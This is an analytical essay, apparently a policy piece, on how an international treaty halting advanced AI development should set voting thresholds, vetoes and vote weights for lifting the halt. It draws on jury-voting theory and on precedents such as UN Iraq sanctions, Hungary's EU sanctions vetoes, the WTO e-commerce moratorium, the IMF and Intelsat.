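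The damage this does depends on R. If the two errors are equally bad, members with evidence of danger vote "safe" 86% of the time. The council then lifts the halt 21% of the time when resuming is unsafe and keeps it 48% of the time when resuming is safe. Both figures would be 5% under a simple majority, so unanimity makes both errors more common. At R = 100, the case against unanimity is weaker. The chance of lifting the halt too early is about 0.011%, which is thousands of times higher than with honest voting but still below the 0.07% of the 11-vote rule. The chance of lifting it too late is 96%, twice as high as under that rule. Unanimity still offers some protection for people who mainly want to avoid early lifting, though much less than the table suggests.

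Adding members doesn't remove the problem. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* notes that under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant doesn't approach zero as the jury grows. The chance does approach zero under a suitable majority rule if the evidence is independent.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people chose between two options, one of which stood for conviction, after each person received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others had to be unanimous. Some also took a straw poll first. For groups that must be unanimous and treat wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal as equally bad, the theory predicts that people whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time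 in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. Many participants voted against their clues.

At the group level, however, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the theory's prediction. Groups of six should in theory convict the innocent about 19% of the time if they must be unanimous, compared with 7% if four honest votes are enough. They explain both findings with a model in which people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often. Under unanimity, one person's mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction.

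It is unclear what this implies for governments, which have more time and more at stake than people in a laboratory. But mistakes and confusion would presumably also make a council that must be unanimous more likely to keep the halt in place, so the larger worry about unanimity is that the halt would be lifted too late rather than too early.

Governments would also talk before they voted. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* challenged the case against unanimity by adding communication and mistrials to the model. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) summarises the result as showing that discussion reveals all the voters' information only if their preferences are very similar. That seems much more likely to be true of jurors than of the US and Chinese governments.

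Bouton and colleagues instead propose separating a "no" vote from a veto. Each member can consent, dissent or veto, and the proposal passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes. A doubtful government can then dissent without blocking the proposal by itself. In their example, three voters each have evidence that is right two thirds of the time. When all three share the same goal, their decision matches their combined evidence about 88% of the time under unanimity and always under majority rule with a veto.

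The model has a second equilibrium in which people vote just as they would under unanimity, although the paper considers it less credible. A state that opposes resumption whatever the evidence can still veto it under either rule. But if negotiators must give some states a veto, this looks like an improvement with little downside. A fifteen-member council, for example, could require 11 "safe" votes and no vetoes.

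### Voting again next year

The possibility of repeated votes strengthens the case for a supermajority. Suppose the council votes every year on fresh, independent evidence. If resumption is unsafe throughout, a simple majority has a 40% chance of lifting the halt at least once in ten years, compared with 0.7% for an 11-vote threshold. If resumption is safe, the halt has only an 11% chance of surviving three votes under the 11-vote threshold, so although that rule often lifts the halt late, the delay is mostly a year or two. Repeated votes help little under unanimity, since the halt would still have a 95% chance of surviving ten honest votes even if resumption were safe.

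Real evidence would change more slowly than this, and the same test might mislead the council every year. But models of irreversible decisions also favour supermajorities. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) study voters who repeatedly choose between staying and leaving. Leaving is final, and the share of voters who would gain from it changes from one period to the next. If 40% would gain on average, never leaving is best for the group once people value the next period at least 83% as much as the current one. Under simple majority rule, the group may still leave quickly, because voters who expect the others to leave soon see little point in holding out and vote for whatever helps them now.

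A government that expected the halt to end next year might vote to end it today for the same reason. A high enough threshold makes that expectation harder to sustain. Moldovanu and Rosar also find that a threshold that is too low can do far more harm than one that is too high. The voters in their model disagree about who gains, not about a hidden danger, so this argument is separate from the one based on R.

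They suggest that a decision to stay should also become permanent if it wins by a large enough margin. That rule would suit a referendum better than an AI halt, which is supposed to end once it is safe to resume.

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, also find that a supermajority rule is best when voters can wait for more information. But they warn that such a rule can make people less cautious in the first vote, sometimes enough to pass a project that would have failed under simple majority, possibly because waiting is less attractive to someone who doubts that a second vote would succeed. Supporters of resumption might likewise push to resume at the first opportunity if they thought another would be hard to get.

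### The cost of reaching agreement

A high threshold can delay the end of a halt. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock point to another drawback, the effort of getting people to agree. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they ask what voting rule a person would choose before knowing which issues will come up.

Such a person faces two burdens. The first is the harm from decisions that others take against their interests. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because anyone can then block a decision that hurts them. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number who must agree, and rises steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs ten votes out of 15, its supporters can turn to someone else when one voter asks too much, but if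 it needs all 15, each voter can demand concessions. The best rule minimises the total of the two burdens.

Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority and favour stricter rules for decisions that could do more damage. Their example is zoning, where changing the permitted use of one plot may require the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. Lifting an AI halt could do far more damage than a zoning change, so by their reasoning it should require a majority well above one half.

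It is unclear whether resuming should require unanimity. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, unanimity protects everyone from other people's decisions. Under a halt, it protects states that fear resumption, while those that would benefit from better AI lose out whenever states fail to agree. Buchanan and Tullock would count that loss as part of the cost of bargaining, which they think might approach infinity in large groups if it includes the bargains that people fail to reach.

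Their argument also assumes that people can't predict which side they will be on. They accept that it has little relevance where permanent coalitions are likely and one already has the advantage. Most governments know that the United States and China lead in AI, so they can guess how a given rule would affect them. The negotiations would therefore probably reflect bargaining power at least as much as any shared estimate of costs.

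Even if everyone agrees on the costs, there may be no single best majority. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that Buchanan and Tullock's result depends on an unstated assumption about the shape of the total cost curve. If the curve has a different shape, the total cost may be lowest when the rule is unanimity or when individuals decide for themselves, or two different majorities may be equally good.

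### Can anyone agree on R?

One objection to the formula is that governments will never agree on R. Some people think lifting the halt early could cause human extinction. Others think delay is the greater danger and might put R below one, and no experiment can settle the disagreement.

But the threshold depends on the logarithm of R, so even large disagreements about R change the required number of votes fairly little. In the council of 15, each extra vote corresponds to a 5.4-fold increase in R. A government that puts R at 100 and one that puts it at 1,000 would set thresholds one vote apart. The council needs nine votes at R = 10, which matches the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer.

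The required majority should also depend on what the parties are voting on. A tenfold increase in the cap, with inspectors still in place, would be much easier to recover from than an end to the ban on superintelligence, so it should need fewer votes. Exempting a single medical project should need fewer still, although the If Anyone Builds It draft requires more votes for such an exemption than for a general increase in the cap.

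Every voting threshold implies a view of R, the ratio of the harm from lifting the halt too early to the harm from lifting it too late, even if nobody discusses it. With even prior odds and voters who are right 70% of the time, requiring 8 votes out of 15 makes sense only if R is at most 2.3. Requiring 11 implies an R between 69 and 377.

This reply is limited because a threshold implies a value of R only for given values of p and s. Suppose one government puts R at 1,000 but is 90% confident beforehand that resumption will be safe. Another puts R at 10, has no view on safety, and thinks voters are right only 60% of the time. Both should choose 11 votes. Negotiators can therefore agree on a number without agreeing on the reasons for it.

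Governments can also test one another's positions by comparing the majority each would accept with the harm it expects from lifting the halt too early. If a government says that lifting early would be a million times worse than lifting late, but accepts 8 votes out of 15 from voters who are each right 70% of the time, it must already be 99.9998% sure before the vote that resuming is safe.

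## Vetoes and states that bargain with their consent

A state whose consent is required to end a halt can demand something in return. Suppose every other party has concluded that resuming is safe, and that waiting costs them a total of $10 billion a month. They would gain by paying the last state any amount below $10 billion for each month of delay avoided. Even if that state has no view about AI, it can ask for anything the others are able to give, such as a loan, a trade concession or support in a border dispute. Diplomats call this linkage, and the governments facing such demands tend to regard it as coercion.

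### What a vote is worth

The others' loss from delay sets the most they would pay. What they actually pay also depends on how the holdout feels about waiting. Let L be the others' monthly loss and h the holdout's own monthly loss. If the holdout consents in return for a payment p, then for each month saved the others gain L − p and the holdout gains h + p. In the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, two equally strong sides split the gain equally, which gives

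p = (L − h)/2.

If L, the other states' monthly loss from delay, is $10 billion, a holdout that is indifferent to delay gets $5 billion for each month saved. A holdout that itself loses $2 billion a month gets $4 billion, and one that gains $4 billion a month, perhaps because its companies are using the time to catch up, gets $7 billion. If the holdout gains more than $10 billion a month, no deal is possible, because the payment it needs is larger than the loss the others want to avoid. The halt would then continue even though nobody doubted that lifting it was safe.

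Each additional veto reduces the supporters' share of the gain from lifting the halt. If m holdouts are all indifferent to delay and split the gain L equally with the supporters, who count as one party, the supporters keep L/(m + 1). One holdout takes half the gain, and nine take 90% of it. Under a supermajority rule, the supporters can turn to another state if one holds out.

Governments don't know each other's L and h, and a holdout has an incentive to exaggerate its patience. Negotiations can therefore drag on or fail even when a deal would have left everyone better off.

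### The same veto can prolong a restriction or end it

In August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, with no end date. In April 1991 it decided that the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. That agreement needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no opposing vote from any of the five permanent members. One permanent member could therefore keep the export ban in place even if the other 14 members wanted to lift it. The legal scholar David Caron named this the "reverse veto" in 1993.

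The United States held that position for most of the decade. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Iraq had obstructed UN inspectors for years, so the Council could not have been sure of this at the time. But given the American position, even proof might not have ended the sanctions. Conditions like those Finke proposes for an AI halt would have the same weakness if a state with a veto could refuse to accept that the parties had met them.

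The roles reversed after the American-led invasion of 2003. The United States now wanted the sanctions lifted, and Russia argued that inspectors should first certify that Iraq had no banned weapons. The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003 without that certification, after the resolution's sponsors agreed to wind down the UN's oil-for-food programme more slowly. Russian companies held large contracts under the programme.

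To counter the reverse veto, Caron proposed that the resolution creating a measure also set a different voting rule for ending it. The Council has more often used expiry dates, which allow one permanent member to end a measure by vetoing its renewal. In August 2023 a Russian veto ended the UN sanctions on Mali, which needed renewal every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel shut down, but the sanctions continued because they have no expiry date.

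Under the MIRI drafts, the cap stays until a council raises it, while under Finke's plan the AI halt ends after five years unless the parties agree otherwise.

### Hungary and the six-monthly vote

Until 2026, the European Union's main sanctions on Russia lapsed every six months unless all 27 member governments renewed them. Hungary, then under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, used the renewal deadlines to make demands.

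Ukraine stopped carrying Russian gas to Europe on 1 January 2025, and Hungary threatened to veto the renewal of EU sanctions on Russia due at the end of that month unless the EU pressed Ukraine to restart. Hungary dropped the threat on 27 January in return for the European Commission's promise to continue talks with Ukraine about gas supplies and to include Hungary and Slovakia in them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Hungary drops Russia sanctions veto after EU pledges gas security talks* (2025). TRT World's *Hungary warns EU sanctions at risk over Ukraine gas blockade* (2025) reported that Orbán threatened four days later to block the next renewal over the same gas dispute.

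In March a separate set of sanctions, on more than 2,400 people and businesses, came up for renewal. Hungary vetoed the renewal three times in a week before agreeing, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom by Hungary’s Orbán* (2025). Péter Szijjártó, the foreign minister, later said that Hungary had asked for nine people to be taken off the list and got three, according to European Pravda's *Hungary demands EU sanctions against several Russian oligarchs be lifted* (2025). The veto may not have won all three removals, since diplomatic sources told Reuters that one of the three, the banker Vladimir Rashevsky, came off because the legal case against him was weak, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) confirmed that the billionaires Mikhail Fridman and Dmitry Mazepin, whom Hungary also wanted removed,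 stayed on the list.

These concessions were modest, given that Hungary had threatened to let the sanctions collapse. The threat was probably less believable because Hungary depended on the EU in many other ways, but Hungary could repeat it at every renewal. A five-year halt renewed every six months would have nine such votes, and one renewed annually would have four. If an AI halt were lifted through a series of small increases in the cap, each needing every veto holder's consent, a state could bargain at each step by threatening to block the increase.

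### How the EU removed one veto

The largest sum at risk was about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money. If a single renewal had failed, Russia could have withdrawn it. EU officials looked for ways around this, including an 81-year-old Belgian wartime decree that only the king could sign (Fortune, 2025). Most of the money was in Belgium, so Belgium alone might have been able to hold it there.

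On 12 December 2025, the EU moved the freeze to a different legal basis, Article 122 of one of its founding treaties, which covers economic emergencies and lets governments decide by qualified majority. That usually means 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population. According to *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025), the freeze now ends only if the Commission proposes ending it and a qualified majority agrees. The regulation also requires that Russia stop its war and pay reparations, and that its actions no longer seriously threaten the European economy.

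The EU thus changed both the default and the threshold. One government could previously end the freeze by withholding its vote, whereas now the freeze continues until 15 governments vote to end it. Members of a halt that needs periodic renewal could make the same change, but only if they had a second legal route. The EU had one because its treaties cover many subjects and contain several voting rules, but an AI treaty would have one only if its drafters included it.

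The change was still contentious, and Orbán called it unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and therefore exceeds the EU's powers under Article 122. Kreilinger warns that governments that opposed the change could retaliate by vetoing other decisions that require unanimity.

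The other Russia sanctions still required unanimity, and the pattern broke only after Hungary's government changed. In June 2026 the member states renewed sanctions for twelve months instead of six, according to ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026). The same report describes Bulgaria blocking the next package.

### Demands on other subjects

India obtained more in 2014 than Hungary did, on an issue only loosely connected to the decision it was blocking. In December 2013 ministers of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes most decisions by consensus, had agreed a treaty to simplify customs procedures. Members were due to adopt the protocol adding it to the WTO's rules by 31 July 2014. India had accepted the text and had little objection to simpler customs, but it blocked the protocol to get firmer protection for its public grain stockpiles, which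 risked breaching WTO limits on farm subsidies. The ministers had promised not to bring cases against such programmes while they looked for a permanent solution, which they aimed to find by 2017. India wanted the promise to last until there was a solution, even if that took longer. It reached a settlement with the United States in November, and the members adopted the protocol and the stronger promise together.

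The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, has been blocked for much longer periods. It needs consensus even to adopt its programme of work. For decades its members have discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Around 2000, China would negotiate this treaty only if the conference also held negotiations on weapons in outer space, which the United States refused. China later relaxed its demand, and in May 2009 the conference agreed on a programme that included the fissile material talks. Pakistan then blocked the talks, and by 2025 they still had not begun.

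Pakistan objects that India has more fissile material, so a ban on new production would make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. It wants the treaty to cover existing stocks too. It also objects to a 2008 decision by the main nuclear exporters to exempt India from restrictions on nuclear trade, which Pakistan says frees India's own uranium for weapons.

The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, since 2017. Each case needed three judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear one. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, made the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the body had repeatedly created obligations that WTO members never agreed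 to.

India settled within four months because it gained little from delay itself and wanted a concession the others could accept. Pakistan and the United States benefit from the blockage itself, because Pakistan can keep producing fissile material and the United States avoids rulings it considers illegitimate. Their h in the formula is strongly negative, so the others may have nothing to offer that is worth as much to them. Some holdouts, then, may not be waiting for a better offer.

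### How a 28-year-old moratorium lapsed

The WTO's moratorium on e-commerce duties is a closer parallel to an AI halt, because its members promised to refrain from an activity. From 1998, they agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads and streaming, and they repeatedly renewed the promise. According to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*, the last renewal, in 2024, ran until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

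At that conference, in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent, but several developing countries opposed this. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that some developing countries linked its length to that of a second moratorium, which they wanted to keep. The second moratorium barred complaints under the WTO's intellectual property agreement against members that had broken no rule but had reduced the benefits another member expected. Members that wanted a long extension of the first moratorium would have to accept a long extension of the second.

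The United States agreed to extend both moratoria until the end of 2030. Its ambassador, Barloon, said in *WTO General Council Meeting Statements* (2026) that 164 members supported this compromise and two did not. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) named the two as Brazil and Turkey. Both moratoria lapsed. Ministers had also agreed on a direction for reforming the WTO, including how it makes decisions, but adopting that plan depended on the e-commerce deal, so it failed too.

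Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) blames the United States for refusing the renewal of about two years that Brazil would accept. Both accounts can be right, because the consensus rule let Brazil veto the longer extension and the United States veto the shorter one. No extension passed, although both countries preferred some extension to none. An AI halt that needs renewal could avoid this outcome with a rule that, if states disagree only about length, the shortest proposed extension takes effect, subject to a minimum of perhaps a year.

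Members kept the compromise open until a meeting in May, when it failed again. The moratorium remained lapsed in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. It had also lapsed in 1999, and members restored it two years later, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. Neither lapse triggered duties automatically, and any government that imposed them could later remove them. A lapse in an AI halt would be harder to reverse, because restoring the halt would not undo any training done in the meantime.

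### Ways around a holdout

The parties could seek consensus until a set deadline and then decide by majority vote. The council of fifteen in the If Anyone Builds It draft would do this after 24 hours. The WTO's founding agreement also provides for a majority vote when consensus fails, with one vote per member. Under that rule, 164 votes to two would have been enough to extend the moratorium. But members almost never vote, partly because large economies don't want to be outvoted by many small ones, and a large economy that lost might ignore the result. In Yaoundé, members had a deadline but no vote, and the offer expired. A majority vote would not have saved the Appellate Body either, because the WTO's rules require consensus for those appointments. An AI treaty could make the vote automatic, so that no government would have to break with custom by asking for one.

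A vote in another forum can get a blocked treaty adopted without bringing it into force. In August 1996 India blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to three. But the treaty takes effect only once 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

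A milder option is a veto that only delays. If one state could delay the end of a halt by at most six months, the most the others would pay for its consent is what they would lose in that time, or $60 billion in the earlier example. They could also use the six months to examine its objection, in case it was sincere.

Under **consensus minus one**, a single member's objection can't block a decision. In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, agreed that it could act without the consent of a state responsible for clear and gross violations of CSCE commitments. It used the rule that July to suspend Yugoslavia. The rule fails if the holdout has an ally that also objects, as Russia has in Belarus. It would have let the WTO adopt an investment agreement that 129 members support, because India was the only remaining opponent after Turkey dropped its objection,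 according to IISD. It wouldn't have saved the e-commerce moratorium, which had two opponents. In the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, consensus minus one would let either the United States or China lift the halt alone.

Under **reverse consensus**, a decision passes unless every member objects. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling by refusing to join the consensus. Under WTO rules, members now adopt the ruling unless they all agree to reject it, and the winner can be expected not to agree. A similar rule applies when a request for a dispute panel comes up a second time. The United States could refuse Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs in November 2026, but it cannot block a second request by itself.

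Reverse consensus failed because it didn't cover appointments to the Appellate Body. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and members cannot adopt the ruling while the appeal is pending. Any member that loses a case, including the United States, has thus recovered much of the blocking power that the rule was supposed to remove, unless it has agreed to another form of appeal.

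Under reverse consensus, a proposal stands unless every government rejects it. This would be a reckless way to lift a halt, since any state could raise the cap by proposing a higher one and not objecting to it. Reverse consensus is better suited to lowering the cap. If the technical staff proposed a reduction, no single government could veto it. The drawback is that the staff and one sympathetic government could then hold the cap very low.

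**Side payments.** The others give the holdout what it wants, or enough of it. This worked with India in 2014 but failed with Hungary in January 2025, because Hungary renewed its demand within the week. A concession is most likely to work when the holdout can block only one decision. Even then, other governments learn that they can gain by objecting. The parties could leave less to bargain over by agreeing in advance how to divide the benefits, for example by promising every member access to the first models trained after the halt, but a state could still ask for more when the decision is due.

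**Going ahead without the holdout.** Barloon said the United States would not "sit idly and wait for 166 Members to agree". The Nation (Thailand) reported that the United States and 18 other WTO members agreed not to impose e-commerce duties on one another from 8 May 2026. Several members have also set up their own appeals arrangement. But a group that acts alone may struggle to get the wider organisation's recognition. A broader e-commerce agreement has 67 participants, but the proposal to bring it into the WTO's treaty system is blocked. The United States also disputes the director-general's authority to act as the agreement's official custodian, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

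A smaller group of states could continue an AI halt among its members after the wider agreement expired, but this would achieve little without the leading AI powers. A group that resumed development without the others' consent would expose everyone to whatever danger the halt was meant to prevent.

### The case for keeping some vetoes

Negotiators may have to grant some vetoes despite their drawbacks, because powerful states seldom let a majority decide matters they consider vital to their security. The founders of the United Nations gave five countries a veto, though many smaller countries objected, partly so that a majority could never commit the organisation to war against a great power. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for controlling atomic energy that would have denied it a veto over punishments. A halt that gives the United States and China a veto is probably better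 than one that neither will join because it has no vetoes.

A veto can also guard against ending a halt too early, provided its holder decides on the basis of safety. Suppose a state that examines the evidence honestly would block 70% of unsafe proposals to resume. If there is an even chance that other states can buy its vote regardless of the evidence, it would block only 35%. This protection is likely to be weakest when the other states are most eager to resume, because they will offer the most then.

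It is hard to choose who should hold a veto over ending the halt. The United States and China are too rich for most others to buy their votes, but their own companies want the halt to end. A country without an AI industry has less to gain directly from ending it, but a much smaller payment might change its vote.

Negotiators who worry more about lifting the halt too early than too late can choose which decisions a veto applies to. They could require the consent of certain states to raise the cap but let a majority lower it. If the halt needed periodic renewal, a majority should be able to renew it too. A state with a veto could then prolong the halt, perhaps for years, but could not end it by withholding its vote.

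A state might also give up its veto over lifting a halt if it could restore the halt afterwards. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran deliberately used the reverse veto in this way. If a participating state reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the UN reinstated the sanctions the following month, although Russia and China disputed its legality. An AI halt would need a faster trigger that states could use on early warning signs, before anyone had proved a breach.

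## Weighting votes by computing power or great-power status

Negotiators who don't want to give powerful states a veto could give them more votes instead. In a weighted vote, states hold different numbers of votes, and a proposal passes when its supporters' votes reach a set threshold. For an AI halt, the obvious basis for the weights is computing power, because the halt mainly restricts the states that have the most of it.

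### What to count

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, or compute. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI that estimates national shares from customs records, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American lead is growing. The United States acquired 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data.

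China's share of computing power depends on how it is measured. 何 reports that it is about 10% by performance but 18% by number of chips, because China relies more on slower chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11% by the electricity the chips draw. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and Beijing could claim votes for those chips only by admitting it had them.

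Drafters would also have to decide which country a chip belongs to. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but some of their data centres are abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Switzerland to nine positions in the wider AI supply chain when it counts companies headquartered there, but to one when it counts what happens on Swiss territory. It adds that neither connection proves government control. According to Epoch AI, American export controls also generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries. A data centre in Malaysia with an American owner and a Chinese tenant could therefore add to the votes of Malaysia, the United States or China.

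Weighting votes by chip production instead would favour Taiwan. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would be very unlikely to accept this. Votes could also be weighted by each state's financial contribution, which would favour wealthy states, or by its population, which comes closest to counting the people who would bear the risk.

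### Votes and power

A state's share of the votes can be very different from its influence over the result. In a hypothetical group of five states, A to E have 70, 16, 5, 5 and 4 votes, and a decision needs 85. A and B can pass it together and each can veto it, while C, D and E never affect the outcome.

The usual measure of influence is the Banzhaf index, which *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) explains. A state is critical to a winning combination of states if the combination would lose without its votes. A state's power is the number of winning combinations in which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all states.

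| Votes needed | A (70 votes) | B (16) | C (5) | D (5) | E (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 67 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 75, A can win with any one of B, C or D. There are 14 winning combinations, and A is critical in all of them. B, C and D are critical in two each, so A has 14 of the 20 critical positions. B's 16 votes give it no more power than C's five. E has one vote fewer than C but no power, because A and E together have 74. At a threshold of 67, A can decide alone.

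Small changes in the weights can have odd effects. If B gave one vote to E, A would still have 70 votes, but its power at the 75-vote threshold would rise from 70% to 79% because it would have four possible partners instead of three. At the 85-vote threshold, B would lose its veto because the others would have exactly 85 votes between them.

Luxembourg was in a similar position in the council of what is now the European Union. From 1958 to 1973, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 votes. Because every other member had an even number of votes, Luxembourg's single vote could never change the outcome.

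If votes were proportional to the compute added since 2022, a two-thirds threshold would let the United States lift a halt by itself. An 85% threshold would give a veto to the United States but not to China, which would have about 10% of the votes. China would have a veto only if the threshold were above 90%, and other countries that together held a tenth of the world's compute could then also block the decision.

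The Banzhaf index treats every combination of states as equally likely, although governments have allies and rivals. It describes the voting rule well but is a poor predictor of how states will vote.

### The veto hidden in the IMF's numbers

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has used weighted votes since the 1940s. Each member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the amount of money it commits to the fund. The IMF's quota formula gives GDP a weight of 50%, openness to the world economy 30%, economic variability 15% and reserves 5%. The quotas members have agreed still differ substantially from the formula's results.

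The United States has 16.49% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. Most decisions need a majority of the votes, but some, including any change in quotas, need 85%. All the other members together have 83.51%, so the United States can veto these decisions even though the rules don't name it as a veto holder. Japan has the next largest share, 6.14%, and can't block anything by itself.

Petróczy calculates that the United States has 23% of the Banzhaf power when a decision needs half the votes. When it needs 85%, the US share falls to 2.9%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, even though the United States is the only country with a veto. This happens because most large members are critical to nearly every winning combination when a decision needs nearly everyone, and the index measures only how members share those critical positions. Anyone designing a rule for ending a halt should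 therefore check separately who can block a decision.

The American veto also covers changes to the weights themselves. The US Congress took more than five years to approve one set of quota reforms after the IMF's board of governors had passed it, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in quotas, which would leave each country's share unchanged. By October 2025, 132 members had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*. Congress still had not approved the increase in April 2026, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters. The IMF later moved the deadline for consent to 15 November, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. Under a similar rule, a halt could continue for years after governments had agreed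 to lift it because one legislature had not acted.

If every country joined a halt with an 85% threshold, the measure used to weight votes would determine which countries had a veto. The table uses the UN's budget shares for 2025 to 2027 as an example of financial contributions.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | States that could block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | United States |
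| IMF votes | 16.5% | 6.1% | United States |
| UN budget shares | 22% | 20% | United States, China |
| Population | 4% | 17% | China, India |

China would also gain a veto if the parties counted chips instead of performance, since its share would then be 18%. A technical annex on how to measure compute could therefore be the most contested part of the treaty.

### Satellites and telephone calls

Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, is one example of how far a leading power will go in sharing control. Under its interim agreements of 1964, members' votes depended on their international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because it could include calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share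 at 60.1% at the start, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%.

The United States still could not take the most important decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%, so it needed some European support. For decisions about budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

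The United States accepted weaker control later in return for a quick agreement at the start. Under the permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, no governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. Under *Article IX*, as reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their voting shares.

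The second route removed the veto that the United States would otherwise have had with 40% of the votes. If the board had 25 governors, 22 of them could overrule the United States, which would need three allies to block a decision. This is a good way to stop one country from blocking a decision alone, but in an AI halt it would also let 22 states with hardly any AI industry raise the cap against the wishes of the United States, China and one other government.

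### Great powers and the Baruch Plan

A treaty can also favour great powers without measuring anything, as the UN Charter does by giving vetoes to the Security Council's five permanent members. By the Banzhaf index, each permanent member has about 16.7% of the voting power and each elected member about 1.7%. The council would reach the same results if permanent members had seven votes each, elected members had one, and a decision needed 39 of the 45 votes.

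In 1946 the United States proposed an exception to this arrangement for nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the system was working. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

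The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. At the time, the United States could count on most UN members, so a majority vote would usually have gone its way. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, argued that his country could not rely on the goodwill of a majority in the control body. In December 1946 the commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without the Soviet Union, which was still developing its own bomb.

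The quarrel over the veto was probably not worth having. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official who had led work on an earlier version of the plan, thought the language on punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly prevent the Soviet Union from accepting it. A majority vote would not have made it easier to punish a great power. The Soviet government did accept that the veto would not apply to the control body's daily work, so there was some room for majority decisions.

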